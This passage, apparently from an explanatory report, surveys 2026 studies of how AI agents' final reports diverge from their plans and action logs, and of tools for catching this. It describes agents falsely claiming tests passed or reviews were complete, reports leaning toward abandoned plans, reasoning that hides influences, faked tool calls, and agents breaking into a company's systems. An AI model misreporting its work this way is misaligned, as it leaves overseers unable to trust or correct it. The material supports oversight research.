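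| Changed plan | Gives notice of the eastern track, then takes the western one | Announces that it will run the tests, then doesn't |
| False claim | Reports that it measured the track, with no measurement in its log | Reports that all tests pass, with no test run in its log |

The website example comes from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, submitted a return and received a success message forged by the researchers. It reported that the task was finished without checking the order's status. The report was wrong but matched the information the model had received.

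A claim is false here if it contradicts the agent's own records or goes beyond them, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Intent is very hard to establish from behaviour. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes how agents in physical or simulated surroundings sometimes reported success before making any progress. The test could not show whether the models had misjudged the situation or were reporting success as a default way to finish.

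Changing the plan is often sensible. For example, a truck that finds the eastern track flooded should go another way. The change misleads operators only if they still expect the original plan.

### Three records of the same work

In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published a study that measures some of these gaps in real work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code. A session can leave three records:

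- the plan, or what the agent wrote that it would do
- the log, or the list of actions it carried out, which the surrounding software records
- the report, or the agent's final message to the developer

To compare the plans, logged actions and reports, the researchers turned each into a sequence of six action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command or test), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and helper agents) and OTHER. They sorted the logged actions with fixed rules. For the plans and reports, they used a language model to pick out the steps and claims, then assigned those to types with further rules.

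They then calculated three measures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

omission = 1 − logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

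Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it, run the tests and fetch an update. It ends up editing the file twice and never fetches the update, but its report includes the update anyway:

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK |
| Log | READ, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Report | WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK |

The plan and the log share READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, so divergence is 1 − 3 ÷ 4 = 0.25. All three steps in the report appear in the plan in the same order, but only two of them, WRITE and EXECUTE, appear in the log. Repair is therefore 3 ÷ 3 − 2 ÷ 3 = 0.33.

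If the report's claims refer to one of the edits and the test run, they cover two of the four logged actions, so omission is 0.5. The false claim about the update doesn't change that figure, because omission measures only what the report leaves out.

### What the reports left out

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so the reports mentioned about 9 percent of the actions on average.

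Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with F1, a measure that penalises both missing actions and invented ones. The average was 0.20, so a reader with only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. (The "reader" here was software, and it had to recover only the types of action, not which files they affected.)

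According to the study's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. In the results, however, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is statistically clear but too small to be much use as a warning.

Agents dropped about 28 percent of their planned steps on average. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, and the median repair score was zero. Reports tended to follow the log when agents kept to their plans, but they leaned more towards the plan the further agents departed from it (a rank correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair). This is the worst time for a report to lean towards the plan, because an operator who knows the plan needs to hear what changed.

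### How far to trust these figures

The omission figure sounds worse than it is. Each claim can match only one action, and the typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Even an excellent report of that length would be scored as omitting at least 93 percent of the actions (1 − 4 ÷ 59). The final message may also cover only the developer's last request, while the log covers the whole session.

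Some of the link between repair and divergence is built into the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. More generally, repair can't exceed the number of planned steps missing from the log divided by the number of steps in the report, so higher divergence leaves more room for positive repair. In the example, that limit is 1 ÷ 3, which is the score the report got.

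However, reports in this study favoured the plan when divergence was high, which the formulas don't guarantee. Controlling for the lengths of the three records also barely changed the result. The finding probably reflects a real effect, but the correlation overstates it. Researchers could estimate the overstatement by randomly swapping reports between sessions and measuring how much of the correlation remained.

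The study was least successful at checking whether the claims were true. A language model judged whether the log supported the claims that simple rules could not match to an action. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand. The model accepted 67 percent of them, and the researchers only 36 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly drew no conclusions from the model's judgments.

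Some of the claims that failed the hand check were simple. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) when it had only inspected existing work.

All the sessions involved coding agents, so the figures may not apply to agents that book travel, and are even less likely to apply to autonomous trucks. The repair result also excludes sessions where the researchers could not recover a plan, which leaves 2,327 sessions. One collection the researchers considered for a comparison outside coding recorded what agents did but not what they wrote.

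### How often reports contain false claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) manually checked 435 reports from the same collection. Of these, 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

To learn what such claims look like, they also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users objected. About 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old one.

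These users had noticed a problem, and resolving it typically took three more user messages and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which developers corrected an agent or objected to its work. Misreporting featured in 23 percent of these episodes. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the episodes themselves became rarer. The growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone, so it may partly reflect a shift to command-line tools. Misreporting featured in 27 percent of episodes there, compared with 20 percent in code editors. The study also could not count false reports that nobody challenged, which matter most for overtrust.

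A controlled test can catch those. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, agents missed at least one file entirely.

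| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users would know to keep looking. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed more than half the defects, and their users had no such warning. Even users who read every word of such a report would trust it too much.

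Smyth and colleagues made the five tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably lead to false claims, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday work. But the tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once.

### Whether stated reasons reflect the real ones

A log can't settle whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones, but researchers can get some evidence by adding an influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it. Across 12 models, the average share of answers that hints changed ranged from 20 to 45 percent.

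*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 55 percent of them, the written reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32 percent, and neither did in 12 percent. Someone reading only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88 percent for someone reading the reasoning.

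So an operator who asks an agent for its reasons may get an answer that omits something the agent has already written in its reasoning. The reasoning is a better source, but it also has limits. The study searched for keywords, which can show that a model mentioned a hint but not that it acknowledged the hint decided its answer. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from tasks such as choosing a route or deleting a file.

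### Whether people find the mistakes

Most agents keep a trace, a step-by-step account of what they did, and a careful operator can check the summary against it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps as text and screenshots.

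In the initial study, people used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong. The figure was 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

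The final study compared the ordinary trace with a version that linked a checklist to the relevant steps. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary trace | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time taken when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

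The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. The better interface apparently didn't help them catch more errors, and the small gain came from rejecting fewer good answers. People's confidence also rose, and it rose most when their judgements were wrong.

The study had 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain. The researchers also made the summaries themselves. When the agent wrongly recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist repeated the mistake, and the green ticks may have made it more convincing.

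Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, had better results with another interface. Eight people using it answered questions about agents' traces 38 percent faster than with an existing display, and their accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. But the questions were about facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Finding a fact in a trace is easier than noticing that the agent should have looked somewhere else. An operator could correctly report that the truck had checked the track's width and still not notice that nobody had checked for mines.

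### Records the agent does not write

If agents can't be relied on to describe their own work, other software can record it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that does this. Each action adds a line to a log with the tool, its inputs, the time, and the files it read and wrote. The line also includes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file's contents do. The software can then label a file as current, stale or unverified without relying on the agent's account.

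The agent should not be able to alter the log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) call for tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them.

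As *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out, even a perfect log shows what the system ran but not why a claim is correct. It also can't expose every error. A log of the product return, for example, would contain the same forged success message that misled the agent.

Checking the result separately, for example by looking up the order's status, protects better against such errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a 3 percent rate of false success claims in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44 to 52 percent elsewhere. These settings may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to make independent checks worth trying first. A position from a separate tracking device would confirm the third truck's arrival better than a second message from the truck.

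### Linking claims to evidence

A complete log is too long for most operators to read, so another remedy is to attach the relevant entry to each claim. *TRACER* (2026) does this for each sentence, recording the tool result that supports it, the exact passage, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that passage. An operator could skim the quotations and spend their time on the inferences.

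Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that a claim about an outcome needs a link to the action that verified it. "I edited the file" can link to the edit, but "The bug is fixed" needs a test run after the edit. If the log has no such test, the interface can mark the claim as unverified.

A link can still point to real evidence that doesn't support the claim. In Yang and colleagues' example, the health check ran and passed, but on the old version. Evidence can also reassure people too easily. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of summaries, some people accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, describes reliably linking claims to evidence as an open problem for long tasks, in which an agent may summarise a result several times before using it.

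Software can check the links too. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, that compares each claim in a report with the full record of the work that preceded it. The detector caught 87 percent of the claims the researchers had judged unfaithful, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model with only a simple instruction to look for unfaithful claims caught 60 percent. The detector did far better than the check that failed in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, which used a smaller model. But Yang's team both wrote the detector's instructions and labelled the reports, so the detector and the labels could miss the same unfaithful claims.

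### Notice when the plan changes

An operator who has approved a plan needs to know when the agent departs from it. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' initial study liked it when the agent adapted its plan to a problem, but some wanted to see more clearly what had changed. The software could compare the plan with the log as the work proceeds and show which planned steps the agent had dropped and which new ones it had added, whether or not the agent mentioned the change.

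Notifying operators of every change would be too much. In the coding sessions, how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later corrected its code. Most departures were probably harmless, such as reading an extra file.

The system would do better to notify the operator when a change affects something they agreed to or could object to. If the third truck slows down on the eastern track, that can wait for the next report. If it switches to the western track, the operator should hear before it turns, because they approved a different route. The software will still classify some important changes as minor.

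### Which omissions matter

A summary has to leave out most actions. This is a natural objection to the coding-session study, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept it. A report that listed all 59 actions would duplicate the log. Similarly, a truck's operator doesn't want to read about every turn of its wheels.

A more useful test is whether the missing fact would change what the operator does next. By that test, a report should usually include:

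- any part of the task that the system did not finish or check
- assumptions it made on the operator's behalf, such as the estimated youth price
- departures from a plan or limit that the operator had approved
- changes that are hard to reverse or affect other people

Suppose a session has 59 actions and three of them matter to the developer: deleting a folder, skipping a failed test and emailing a client. One report makes four claims, three of which cover these actions. Another makes four claims, all about files the agent read. Both reports have an omission score of 93 percent, even though the second leaves out all three actions that matter.

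Researchers could measure this directly by having experienced operators mark the important events in each log without seeing the report, then counting how many of those events appear in the report. Smyth and colleagues' test comes close, since it records both the files an agent skipped and the defects it failed to report.

Which facts matter also depends on what the operator knows. "Truck 3 arrived at 15:52" would be a good enough report for most people, even if the truck had used the eastern track. For an operator who has heard about mines, the route is the most important fact in the log, because the fourth truck may be about to take the same route.
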